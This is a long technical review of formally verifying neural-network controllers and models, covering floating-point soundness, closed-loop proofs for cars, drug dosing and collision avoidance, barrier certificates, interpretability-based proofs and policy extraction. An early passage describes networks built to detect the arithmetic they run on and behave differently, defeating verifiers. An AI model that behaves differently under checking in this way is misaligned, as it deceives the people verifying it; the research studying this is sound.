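A network can compute this sum from hidden units that always output B or 1. Over the real numbers, d is 0, so the new controller is as safe as the old one, and a verifier can prove this. But if the computer adds from left to right, −B − 1 rounds to −B, adding B gives 0, and adding 1 gives 1. Then d = 1, and the controller adds 10 units of water to a full tank.

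If the computer adds −B and B first, d is 0 and nothing goes wrong. The order can differ between machines, and on graphics processors, which add many numbers in parallel, it can differ even between runs. A carefully written verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its bounds contain the exact real result. This doesn't help if the verifier adds −B and B first and the deployed program uses the other order.

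Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find cases where two verifiers gave wrong guarantees. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic they run on and behave differently as a result. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They distinguish bounds on a network's exact output, which good verifiers provide, from bounds on the output that the deployed program computes, which they argue are much harder to compute.

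These networks were built to deceive, and a network from ordinary training rarely contains sums like the one in d. Its rounding errors are usually small. The attack matters most when the person who supplies the network has a reason to cheat, as with the kernel bugs in Lean. But small rounding errors can also invalidate a proof made in good faith if it leaves no margin for error. The one-unit controller keeps a full tank at exactly 100, so any upward error in its order at that level would cause an overflow.

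The natural remedy is to prove a limit on the rounding error and leave that much margin. If rounding changes the tank controller's order by at most 0.001, a proof over the real numbers that the level never exceeds 99.999 shows that it stays at or below 100 when the program runs. *TorchLean* supports such arguments with a model in which every operation computes the exact result and then rounds it. Each operation has a rule for how much error it passes on, and an induction over the graph combines these rules into a limit for the output. For the controller with the extra term, any valid limit would be at least 10, so that controller would fail the check.

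TorchLean also defines 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit, including special values such as infinity. It proves that this definition matches the rounding model for basic operations such as addition, multiplication and square roots, as long as the result is not too large to represent. Running this definition inside Lean is slow. In one experiment with a neural controller, a search for counterexamples took 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with the bit-level arithmetic.

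The remaining step is to show that the hardware follows the model. Compilers may reorder additions or merge a multiplication with an addition, and some processors replace very small numbers with zero. The standard for floating-point arithmetic largely leaves functions such as the exponential to software libraries, which can give slightly different results. TorchLean doesn't prove that any particular machine matches its definition, so a theorem about a deployed network has to state this match as an assumption, which someone must justify for the machine and software in use.

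## Can a system with a neural network inside be proved safe as a whole?

A verifier can prove that the one-unit tank controller, f(x) = ReLU(10 − 0.1x), satisfies x + f(x) ≤ 100 at every level x from 0 to 100. Induction over time then extends this bound to runs of any length, as it did for the decision tree, without using any other fact about the controller.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write this division of labour as two claims:

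$$\psi(N) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall f.\ \psi(f) \to \Phi(W(S(f)))$$

The system consists of a trained network and the ordinary software around it. A person looks for a condition on the network's inputs and outputs, then uses a proof assistant and a model of the physical world to prove that the system would meet its safety requirement if the network were replaced by any function that satisfies the condition. A network verifier then proves that the trained network satisfies the condition.

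Other tools follow the closed loop forward in time and compute, after each step, a set that contains every state the system could be in. This needs no invariant, but the overestimates add up. Suppose the tank's level starts between 0 and 50 and the tool uses interval bounds. Its upper bound on the level is 60 after one step, 70 after two and 110 after six, even though the controller is safe. Tighter bounds postpone the problem, but Daggitt and colleagues report that such tools rarely get beyond a few hundred steps.

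### A car in a crosswind

The standard small example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, with a wind blowing from the side. Let p be the car's distance from the centre line, v its sideways velocity and w the wind speed. At each step the wind changes by at most 1 and the car moves sideways by v plus the new wind speed. A sensor then measures the position with an error of at most 0.25. The network receives the new reading s′ and the previous reading s, and outputs a change in velocity. *Vehicle* describes a proof in the proof assistant Agda that the car never leaves the road, provided that

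$$|f(s', s) + 2s' - s| < 1.25 \quad \text{whenever } |s'| \le 3.25 \text{ and } |s| \le 3.25$$

The proof uses structural induction on the list of wind changes and sensor errors, so induction over time becomes induction on a datatype.

One invariant that works is that p + v + w lies strictly between −2 and 2. The next position is this sum plus a wind change of at most 1, so it is less than 3 metres from the centre line and the car is still on the road. The new reading is then within 3.25, and the condition on the network applies. Substituting the new velocity gives

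$$p' + v' + w' = r + e - 2e'$$

where r is the expression between the bars in the condition, and e and e′ are the old and new sensor errors. The right side is smaller in size than 1.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 2, so the invariant holds again.

The condition allows the network's output to differ from the formula s − 2s′ by less than 1.25. A one-line program that computes this formula would also keep the car on the road, so this car doesn't need a network. The method is useful when a network is also trained for goals that are hard to program, such as comfort or fuel economy, and the condition only limits its output.

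### The embedding gap

The proof is about metres, but the network never receives metres. Networks learn best from inputs on a common small scale, so ordinary code first converts each reading x to (x + 4)/8, which turns the range from −4 to 4 metres into the range from 0 to 1. In the verifier's query, the limits of ±3.25 metres therefore become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the condition on the output y becomes

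$$2.75 < y + 16x_0 - 8x_1 < 5.25$$

where x₀ and x₁ are the converted readings. An expert on cars could check the original condition but would struggle to recognise this one. *Vehicle* introduced the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about physical quantities with proofs about a network's converted inputs and outputs. Developers usually write the specification three times, for the training code, the verifier and the proof assistant, and nothing checks that the versions agree. If the car's software divided by 10 instead of 8, the verifier could prove a true statement about a system that nobody is driving.

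The paper's tool, also called Vehicle, is a specification language with a compiler. The user writes the condition once, in metres, together with the conversion. The compiler produces a loss function for training, queries for the verifier Marabou, and a statement for the proof assistant. For the car, it produces two queries, one for each side of the inequality. If Marabou finds no solution to either, the condition holds.

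The proof assistant accepts Marabou's answer without checking it, so the trusted base includes Marabou as well as Vehicle's compiler. Certificates like those in the previous section could remove Marabou from it, but Vehicle doesn't use them yet. Vehicle does record a fingerprint of the network file, and in Agda and Rocq the proof stops working if someone retrains the network without verifying it again.

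### Doses that add up

Daggitt and colleagues extended Vehicle from Agda to Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra, and proved the car safe in all four. They also used Rocq for a system that changes continuously, which they believe is a first for a general-purpose proof assistant. In this system, a network sets doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) describes the medical side. The network calculates a dose every 12 hours from the drug's concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

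After each dose, the concentration rises to a peak and then falls. In the model, the height of the peak is proportional to the dose. If c is the concentration when the network chooses a dose f(c), and k is the peak caused by one unit of the drug, the condition on the network is

$$c + k\,f(c) \le C_{\mathrm{safe}}$$

The proof is by induction on the number of doses and assumes that each dose peaks before the next is given. The drug from earlier doses is then already declining, and the new dose adds at most k f(c). The exponential curves appear only in the Rocq proof, which takes about 1,200 lines. Marabou checks a linear condition in which a safe approximation replaces k, and it proved this condition for a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units.

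The theorem doesn't guarantee that treatment works, since a network that never prescribed anything would satisfy it. The theorem as printed also has a gap, because its formula for the total concentration adds up only the doses that the network prescribed. If the patient already has some of the drug in the blood when treatment starts, the true concentration can be higher than the total that the theorem bounds. This looks easy to fix by adding the leftover drug to the formula as one more declining term.

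### From a proved envelope to a query

Many physical systems lead to conditions that contain squares, such as the squared speed in a braking distance, and Vehicle can't pass these to Marabou. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a method for such cases. It starts from a control envelope, which is a controller that may choose freely among permitted actions, like the train controller that could always brake but could accelerate only with enough track ahead. An expert uses an invariant to prove the envelope safe in KeYmaera X. ModelPlex then derives a formula that specifies which actions are permitted in each state.

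A shield would evaluate this formula while the system runs. Teuber and colleagues instead use a network verifier before the system runs to check whether the network chooses a forbidden action in any state that satisfies the invariant. If there is no such state, the network takes only actions the envelope allows. The proof in KeYmaera X already covers every sequence of permitted actions, however long, so its guarantee for unlimited time also applies to the network.

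The envelope should leave the network some choice. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) gives a simplified car-following example in which the network must brake at full strength or harder in every state from which a collision is still avoidable. This is safe but leaves the network almost nothing to decide. In the version by Teuber and colleagues, the car may also hold its speed or accelerate if the distance allows.

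To handle the squares, the method encloses each curved condition between straight pieces and passes the resulting linear queries to an existing verifier, nnenum. A counterexample may be real or may exist only because the straight pieces are inexact. Each counterexample lies in a region where the network is linear, so an SMT solver can check the original curved condition there with no more variables than the network has inputs. The method is therefore correct whether it reports a proof or a counterexample. It also groups cases that share the same inputs. In the largest study, it needed about 19,000 queries, while simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion.

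The networks in that study give pilots vertical collision-avoidance advisories. Each has 270 ReLUs, and the previous advisory determines which network is used next. Teuber and colleagues took the envelope and invariant from the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved for ACAS X, and considered intruders in level flight. Of the eight networks they checked, only those for the previous advisories "Do Not Climb" and "Do Not Descend" were safe. These proofs took 21 and 17 minutes. The other six were unsafe, and listing all the regions where they fail took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. In one case, the network reverses an earlier advisory to climb and tells the pilot to descend, which leads to a near collision six seconds later.

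Only two of the eight networks are safe, so the whole system is not, because one advisory can hand control to an unsafe network. Even those two failed in some situations where the intruder was climbing or descending. The more useful result for a pilot may be the exact description of the failures, which designers can use to retrain the networks or decide when a backup should take over. The method also worked on a simpler cruise-control problem, taking between 47 and 300 seconds to prove a network safe or list its failures. A controller that steered an airship through gusts performed very well in tests, but the analysis found large regions in which unlikely gusts would make it fail.

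In these proofs, people joined the KeYmaera X part and the verifier's result with an argument on paper, as Daggitt and colleagues (who include Teuber) point out. Vehicle makes this connection by machine, but it can't yet use the verifiers that handle nonlinear conditions.

### Splitting the inductive step

Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, automated another part of the work. Given a candidate invariant, they want to prove that one step of the network followed by one step of the environment preserves it. An SMT solver can read this as a single formula, but the network makes the formula too large. Network verifiers can handle the network, but the ones they tried could not express how the environment responds. They therefore introduce an intermediate statement, the bridge, and prove two smaller claims:

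$$\text{invariant} \wedge \text{network} \to \text{bridge}, \qquad \text{bridge} \wedge \text{environment} \to \text{invariant}'$$

where the prime means that the invariant holds after the step.

For the tank, a bridge that only limited the order to between 0 and 10 would be too weak, because an order of 10 at level 100 causes an overflow. The bridge has to relate orders to levels, and could begin "the level is at most 50 and the order at most 10, or the level is between 50 and 75 and the order at most 5". A decision tree already contains such a list of cases. For a network, the algorithm has to build the list. It uses bound propagation to compute bounds on the outputs for each piece of the invariant, and an SMT solver to check the environment's response. If a piece fails, the algorithm splits it into smaller ones. The algorithm may never finish, as with interval bounds on the one-unit tank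 controller.

Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on an object that a network steers through a two-dimensional maze. The networks had two hidden layers of equal size. These are the times in the version without random disturbances, with a limit of one hour:

| Hidden units | Single formula | With a bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 52 s | 0.7 s |
| 2 × 56 | 1,204 s | 0.4 s |
| 2 × 64 | timed out | 0.8 s |
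| 2 × 1,024 | timed out | 1.9 s |

The single formula timed out on every network larger than 2 × 56. With the bridge, every check finished within six seconds, including those with disturbances. One network, of size 2 × 128, failed the check. It may still always stay in the safe area, since the step may fail only from states it never reaches, as happened with the altered tank controller and the multiples of 5.

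The speed-up is impressive, but the maze is an easy case. It has two inputs, a simple rule of motion, and a rectangular invariant that Zhou and Tripakis supplied themselves.

### Learning the invariant

Finding the invariant can be the hardest part, and a second network can sometimes do it. A barrier function B assigns a number to each state such that

1. B is at most 0 in every starting state,
2. B is above 0 in every unsafe state, and
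3. no step leads from a state where B is at most 0 to one where it is above 0.

The states with B ≤ 0 then form an invariant that contains no unsafe state. Barrier functions include x − 100 for the tank and v − 2s for the recurrent controller, where s is the free space and v is a smoothed value that is never negative. A learning algorithm could search for such a function without being given the meaning of any variable.

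*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A network learns to satisfy the three conditions on sampled states, with a loss that penalises violations. An SMT solver then searches all states for a violation. If it finds one, that state is added to the samples and training continues. If it finds none, the network is a certificate of safety. The same procedure can train the controller along with its certificate.

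Daggitt and colleagues object that the core of such a safety argument is itself an unverified network that nobody can interpret. The network is unverified only where researchers skip the solver, as Teuber and colleagues say some have done. Once a sound solver has checked the three conditions for every state, the guarantee is as strong as one from a handwritten invariant, but engineers lose an explanation they could examine for mistakes in the model.

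Size is a more serious limitation. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) reports that most methods that learn a controller and a barrier together assume complete knowledge of the system and rely heavily on SMT solvers, which scale poorly to deep networks. Recent work tries several ways around these limits. Abate reports that some researchers drop the solver and derive a statistical guarantee from the training samples, which is weaker than a proof for every state. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains on sets instead of single points. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model writes the certificate and an SMT solver or Lean checks it.

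Certificates also work for systems with random disturbances. Suppose a function V is never negative, its expected value never rises from one step to the next, and it is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If V starts at 0.01, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 per cent, however long the system runs. Such a certificate limits the total risk directly, unlike the shields that allowed a new risk at each step.

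### When the network sees through a camera

The networks in these proofs have few inputs, with two for the car and the maze and five for the drug. Each system also has a model simple enough to reason about and a requirement on measurable quantities. Even a physical system can fall outside these limits. For a gliding drone, *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) found no tool that could express the ideal property, because one could not handle unlimited time, another could not handle differential equations, and the drone's motion was too complex for KeYmaera X. The study instead checked two simpler properties, one without the full dynamics and one over a limited time.

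A model must also match the system it describes. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved that a model of a car in a single highway lane never collides, however long the trip. When they applied the model to the simulator that came with the problem, they found inconsistencies between the simulator and its written specification, and many counterexamples.

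Now suppose the tank's network reads the level from a camera image. The safety condition becomes

$$x + f(\text{image}) \le 100 \quad \text{for every image the camera can produce at level } x$$

The large number of pixels means this takes a lot of computation to check, but the more basic obstacle is that nobody has a formula for the set of images that show a tank at level 72, in every light and with every kind of dirt on the lens. Robustness proofs around some photographs would leave out most of these images.

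Engineers can use one network to estimate the level from the image and a separate controller to act on the estimate. The decision tree from earlier is safe if the reading is at most 5 units too low, so the closed-loop proof still holds if the network's estimate stays within that limit. But this accuracy is now an assumption. Tests can support it, but no verifier can prove it without a description of the images.

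A proof about a system with a language interface also lacks a model of the world. For an assistant that answers customers' letters, the next state depends on how people react, and nobody can write an update rule for that as they can for water or wind. Often there is no formal definition of a harmful letter either. *Vehicle* describes its method as not easily applicable to vision and language because these fields lack clear criteria for correctness.

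### Prove the network or filter its actions?

A shield can often provide the same safety guarantee with much less computation, because it evaluates the ModelPlex formula only in the system's current state, not in every state of the invariant. Its proof also doesn't depend on any facts about the network. Even the six unsafe collision-avoidance networks could advise pilots safely, within the model, if a shield replaced every advisory that didn't satisfy the formula.

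Verifying the network in advance also shows engineers where it fails before anyone depends on it. As long as the system behaves as the model assumes, a network that passes never needs correcting, so nothing has to interrupt it and no backup action is needed. If the network fails in only a few regions, engineers can estimate how often a shield would intervene.

A shield still needs information about the state. If that information comes only from the network's camera, the shield depends on the same unproved estimate as the network. With a separate float gauge in the tank, the shield can enforce the level limit even if the network misreads the image, and the proof requires only the assumption that the gauge is accurate.

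## Can a network be made provable by understanding it, or replaced by a program?

Proofs about trained networks take a lot of work, largely because nobody can say what each layer is for. Mechanistic interpretability aims to fix this by studying the weights until a person can describe the algorithm they implement. Another approach is to replace the network with a program that does the same job.

### A proof built on an explanation

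Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers from different random starting weights to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention layer and a width of 32. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92 per cent of all inputs. The aim was to prove a lower bound on each one's accuracy. Unlike a reachability property, such a theorem allows some wrong answers.

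Each proof has two parts. The first is a program C that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The second is a theorem, proved once on paper, that for every network of this design the number is at most the network's true accuracy. Running C on the actual weights completes the proof, just as running the tank's checker completed the proof for one tree. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations C performs.

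The simplest C runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, and counts the right answers. This takes a minute or so, but each additional number in the input multiplies the work by 64. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told Filan that twenty numbers would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4. Running only half the inputs and counting the rest as wrong always shortens the proof, but it proves only about half the accuracy. An explanation of the network has to give a better trade-off between the length of the proof and the accuracy it proves.

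The explanation is that the attention layer gives larger numbers exponentially more weight, about 3.4 times as much to 50 as to 49, and then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

The first shorter proof needs little of this. Attention takes a weighted average, so the network's result on a mixed input lies between its results on simpler ones. To show that it handles 50, 10, 3, 20 correctly, it is enough to check inputs with the same largest and last number and at most one other value, such as 50, 10, 10, 20 and 50, 3, 3, 20. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary (the 64 possible numbers), however long the input is. Still shorter proofs use the whole explanation and consider only pairs of numbers at a time, assuming the worst about everything else. These are the averages over the 151 networks:

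| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The first step makes the proof about 4 million times shorter and loses less than five percentage points, while the second makes it only 16 times shorter and loses 25.

The sub-cubic proofs lose accuracy because, like the interval bounds that failed on the tank, they combine worst cases that can't occur together. When two terms depend on the same number, Gross and colleagues recover part of the loss by moving that number's average effect from one term into the other, so that the proof can't use two different values for it. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9 per cent accuracy.

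The bounds also depend on how well the explanation fits the network. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for networks whose attention weights were closer to the simple pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a good explanation should give a tight bound from a short proof.

### Noise without a pattern

An explanation of a network never accounts for every weight, so a proof based on it has to bound the effect of the rest. Suppose 100 leftover terms each add or subtract 0.1. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel, and their sum is typically around 1 in magnitude. But a proof can't rely on the signs being random. Without information about the actual terms, its bound has to be 10, which is the sum if all the signs match.

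The transformer's attention scores come from a product of four matrices. The product is very close to a simple pattern, and its largest component is about 620 times the next. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large and the proof guaranteed nothing. Multiplying the matrices together solves the problem here, but Gross told Filan that in a larger network with non-linear steps between the matrices, this would amount to running the network on every input. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

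### How negative is the result?

Some people who work on formal verification read the paper as close to a negative result. They base their case against verifying trained networks on its proofs, where the computation required grows almost with the cube of the model's width, even for toy transformers.

The cube in the paper belongs to the vocabulary, not the width. With v for the size of the vocabulary, k for the length of the input and d for the width, the number of operations grows as

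$$v^3k^2 \ \text{(cubic)} \qquad\qquad v^2k^2 + v^2d \ \text{(sub-cubic)}$$

The second expression grows cubically only if vocabulary and width increase together. If the width alone doubles, the computation at most doubles. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 4,000, the term v²d is 10¹³, which a modern graphics processor can handle in seconds or minutes. The growth rate is therefore manageable. These proofs are out of reach because nobody knows how to get a useful bound on a real language model from a proof of anything like this length.

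Gross largely agrees with the critics about existing models. He told Filan that he doesn't expect compact proofs about deployed models unless developers train them to be more interpretable. He originally wanted the proofs themselves, but they are so hard to get that he came to value them mainly as a measure of understanding. Still, he has found no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, and he thinks they may be possible where the stakes are high enough for developers to change the model to fit a partial explanation. He and the critics disagree mainly about whether that is worth attempting.

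Gross is also a corresponding author of *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which tries to automate the explanation. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe the activity in all of a model's layers by one short list of active features. The proof first works out how well the model would perform if this description were exact. It then bounds the error ε of the description layer by layer:

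$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \eta_l$$

Here K is the layer's Lipschitz constant and η is the error that the layer introduces. As with the product of norms, the errors can multiply with depth. The bounds are informative for a single layer, but they guarantee nothing about a whole model, even one with 33 million parameters.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses network verifiers to bound the difference between single layers of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the interpretable networks that researchers study in their place. The difference is substantial and grows in later layers. Deliberate attempts to find large errors also succeeded more in later layers, so loose bounds don't explain the growth. Retraining one replacement network with verification in mind cut the proved bound by about 90 per cent. The verifiers don't yet scale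 to the full model. For vision models, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verifiers to find parts of a network that provably agree with the whole network across a continuous region of inputs.

These results support the critics' view of language models as they are. They also fit Gross's view that training can make proofs easier, but the two language-model papers retrained only the stand-ins, so they don't test his proposal to change the model itself.

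### Estimates without proof

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way to deal with the noise is to stop assuming the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped fund their work, is pursuing this idea. It wants to use a network's structure to calculate how often the network will do something catastrophic, without proving that the answer is right.

The motivating example in ARC's *Competing with sampling* is a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. If the network's structure shows that they are independent, the estimate is 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case. A proof based only on the three probabilities could establish only that the risk is at most one in a million, because the conditions might always occur together, in which case the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ is too low by a factor of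 a trillion.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, says that structure can always do at least as well as sampling. For every network design there should be an estimator G, and for every setting θ of the weights an explanation π not much longer than the weights themselves, such that

$$\bigl(G(\theta, \pi, \varepsilon) - \text{true average}\bigr)^2 \le \varepsilon^2 \cdot \text{variance of the output}$$

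in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. Averaging that many random runs gives the same accuracy. With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator may take as long as 10,000 runs.

In this version, the explanation could just state the true average, so ARC's full version adds a randomly chosen second input that changes the question and requires the estimator to do well on average over these questions. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which has no formal definition yet but roughly means that it deduces its answer from the structure. If it runs 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, it may not assume that the other inputs also give 1 unless the explanation gives a reason.

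The explanation can be as large and unreadable as the network, because only an algorithm has to use it. ARC also does not require the estimator to check that the explanation is true, whereas a proof checker does check a verifier's certificate.

The best evidence so far concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study plain layered networks with random weights. Their method works through the layers in order, as bound propagation does, but tracks averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of the values instead of guaranteed ranges. For networks with polynomial activation functions, width n and fixed depth, they prove that the method can reach a given average error with about n times less computation than sampling, provided the error is small enough. In experiments with ReLU networks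 of width 256, the method was sometimes more than 100 times as accurate as sampling for the same computation, and its advantage was larger for rarer events.

Random weights have little structure, so the errors tend to cancel, but training can arrange the weights so that the errors no longer do. ARC reports partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained, but these are still far from language models.

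### Keeping the explanation and discarding the network

The explanation of the small transformer fits in a few lines of code:

```
largest(cons(h, nil))  = h
largest(cons(h, t))    = max(h, largest(t))
```

The second line applies when t is not empty. A short structural induction proves that this program returns the largest element of every non-empty list, of any length. Proving that the transformer does nearly the same for four numbers took millions of operations and still gave up some accuracy. Both the computation and the loss came from connecting the explanation to the weights, a step that is unnecessary if a developer runs the program instead of the network.

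For controllers, this approach is called policy extraction. The best-known early system is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama presented in 2018 in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. VIPER trains a decision tree to imitate a network. A tree trained only on the network's own runs may make a small mistake and reach a state the network never visits, where it has no examples to follow. VIPER therefore also runs the tree and adds the states it reaches to the training data, each labeled with the action the network would have taken. It gives more weight to states in which a wrong action would do more harm. For a toy version of the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree that provably never loses. In that game and the other two problems reported in the paper, the trees performed as well as the networks.

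The proof has to be about the tree, because imitation alone guarantees nothing. A simple imitation of the two-unit tank controller is

If(x ≤ 80, Act(10), Act(5)),

where 5 is the network's average order between 80 and 100. At level 96 the network orders 2, which is safe. The tree orders 5, and the tank can reach 101. The checker for tank programs rejects this tree at once, and a slightly larger tree would pass.

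### A readable formula that never settles

Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, looked for such failures in a standard benchmark, a pendulum that a motor has to swing upright and keep there. They trained a deep network, searched for short formulas that imitate it, and tuned the numbers in the formulas to improve their scores. Imitation without this tuning worked badly, with an average score of −1,061. One of the tuned formulas is

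$$a = -\frac{(1.30\,\omega + 4.18\sin\theta)\cos\theta + 0.36\sin\theta}{0.52}$$

where θ is the angle from upright, ω the speed of rotation and a the motor's force. They tested each controller in the simulator used for training and in one that calculates the same physics with a different numerical method. These are average scores over 100 runs, where 0 would be perfect:

| Controller | Training simulator | Other simulator |
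|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | −157 | −304 |
| Formula from earlier work | −150 | −703 |
| Formula tuned by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 |
| Formula tuned by gradient (above) | −207 | −604 |

In the training simulator, the two best formulas seem to lose little or nothing. But averages can hide rare failures, so Cyranka and colleagues searched for the worst runs. They proved that, with the formula above controlling it, the pendulum can enter an endless cycle and never come to rest upright, even in the training simulator. The cycle is stable, so a pendulum that starts close to it stays close. For the other two formulas, they proved that such cycles exist under changed simulator settings.

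To prove that a cycle exists, they write it as a system of equations in which each state must lead to the next, and the last must lead back to the first, apart from whole turns. A computer finds an approximate solution. The computer then shows, using intervals that account for all rounding, that a correction step moves any two points near this solution closer together and keeps them nearby. The step therefore has exactly one fixed point in that region, and this point is a true cycle.

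Cyranka and colleagues conclude that simpler controllers are less robust. The pendulum results support this, but the results for balancing a pole on a moving cart are less clear. The worst run they found for a small network on the cart task was far worse than any they found for the formula. Even the deep network had a very bad run when they halved the simulator's time step. They also proved that the deep network has endless cycles on this task, although these stay close to the goal.

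The pendulum formula is easy to read, but reading it doesn't reveal the cycle. Extraction makes a controller easier to analyse, and the analysis may show that the controller is bad. A developer who skips the proof because the formula looks simple could end up with a worse controller than the original network.

### Code that arrives with its proof

If a specification exists, a language model can write the program and the proof directly, without anyone training a network first. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, call this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding" from an informal description. They gave language models 12,504 formal specifications. The models produced verified programs for 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean.

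Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an SMT solver, while in Lean the model has to supply more of it. The three sets of tasks also differ, so the rates can't be used to compare the languages directly. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance was comparable across the three languages on another benchmark, which states the same problems in each.

Li and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write Lean proofs about programs. The model breaks a theorem into simpler lemmas, discards false ones using automatic tests, and proves the rest one by one. It solved 62 per cent of 427 tasks, 2.6 times as many as the strongest system they compared it with, and the success rate was still rising as they allowed more search. The proofs average more than 130 lines. The tasks supply both the program and its specification, so the job is narrower than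 vericoding.

Such progress makes proofs easier to find, but it doesn't shorten the shortest possible proof. Most ordinary programs have reasonably short proofs and the work lies in finding them, so a better prover helps a great deal. For a trained network, even the shortest proof may be too long. Gross measures how long a proof takes to check and doesn't count the time spent studying the network. A perfect prover would still have to write out millions of cases if no shorter argument existed. Better AI can help with networks by finding explanations that people have missed, and the crosscoder work is an attempt to automate that search. If the noise has no short explanation, the developer has to change the network, replace it, or settle for an estimate.

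### What would the program be proved against?

The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the vericoding benchmark, has conjectured that more of a network's knowledge will become extractable as networks improve. A better network may have learned a cleaner rule in place of many special cases, as the small transformer did. Gross and colleagues mention another small success, work by Michaud and others that turns small recurrent networks into programs. The evidence from larger models is less encouraging. *Interactions between crosscoder features* trained crosscoders whose features interfered less with each other but were somewhat less accurate, and found that this trade-off was much the same across three orders of magnitude in model size. This suggests that size alone makes extraction neither easier nor harder, but the evidence is indirect, since a larger model isn't necessarily a better one and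 a crosscoder isn't a program.

Even if the conjecture is right, an extracted program needs a specification before anyone can prove it correct. The complete specification for the tank is to place the largest order, up to 10, that can't cause an overflow. The program min(10, 100 − x) meets this specification, and the proof takes two cases. Sorting, compiling and encryption also have complete specifications, and so do many rules about who may do what with a company's data.

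Other tasks have a clear specification for the answer but no good method of finding it. For example, the rules for a valid delivery schedule are easy to state, but finding a cheap schedule that follows them is hard. A network can propose schedules, and a small program that has been proved correct can reject the invalid ones, so nobody has to understand or replace the network.

Driving has only a partial specification, and tasks such as recognising a cat or giving good advice have no specification of their main requirement. A program extracted from a network for such a task might be easier to inspect and correct. One could try to prove that the program agrees with the network, but this would not show that the program is correct, and the proof would still have to deal with the noise in the network's weights.

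## How much safety do such proofs add for advanced AI systems?

Suppose a proof assistant has checked that the decision tree for the tank never lets the level exceed 100, and an engineer now connects the tree to a real valve. Whether the real tank overflows depends on the proof's trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a checked proof to mean what it says. It has five layers:

1. The kernel must reject invalid proofs, which Lean's failed to do in the cases from 2026. The axioms must also be consistent. A user can declare any statement an axiom, including "every controller is safe". Since Act(10) is provably unsafe, this axiom would make it possible to prove anything.
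2. The proof is about a definition inside the proof assistant, and other software has to turn that definition into machine code. Rocq can translate it into OCaml, for example, and an OCaml compiler does the rest. Unless both steps come with proofs, either can introduce an error.
3. The hardware must carry out each instruction as its documentation describes.
4. The model of the environment must cover what really happens. In the tank's model, water enters only through the valve and the sensor reads the true level.
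5. The specification must express what people want. "The level never exceeds 100" permits an empty tank.

In *Speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment strategy is based on formal proof*, Dougherty warns that a proof nobody understands is only evidence, even after a checker has accepted it. If aliens sent us a gigabyte of Rocq code as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, we should still have doubts. Dougherty considers a bug in the prover or a mistake in the formalization more likely than a failing transistor. Checking the proof with a second kernel helps catch prover bugs. To catch formalization mistakes, someone has to read the theorem and its definitions, which takes a few minutes for the tank but can be a large job for an operating system.

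### Where verified software has failed

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together over a network, by reading the code and testing it. Some of the bugs made servers crash or return wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified core to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

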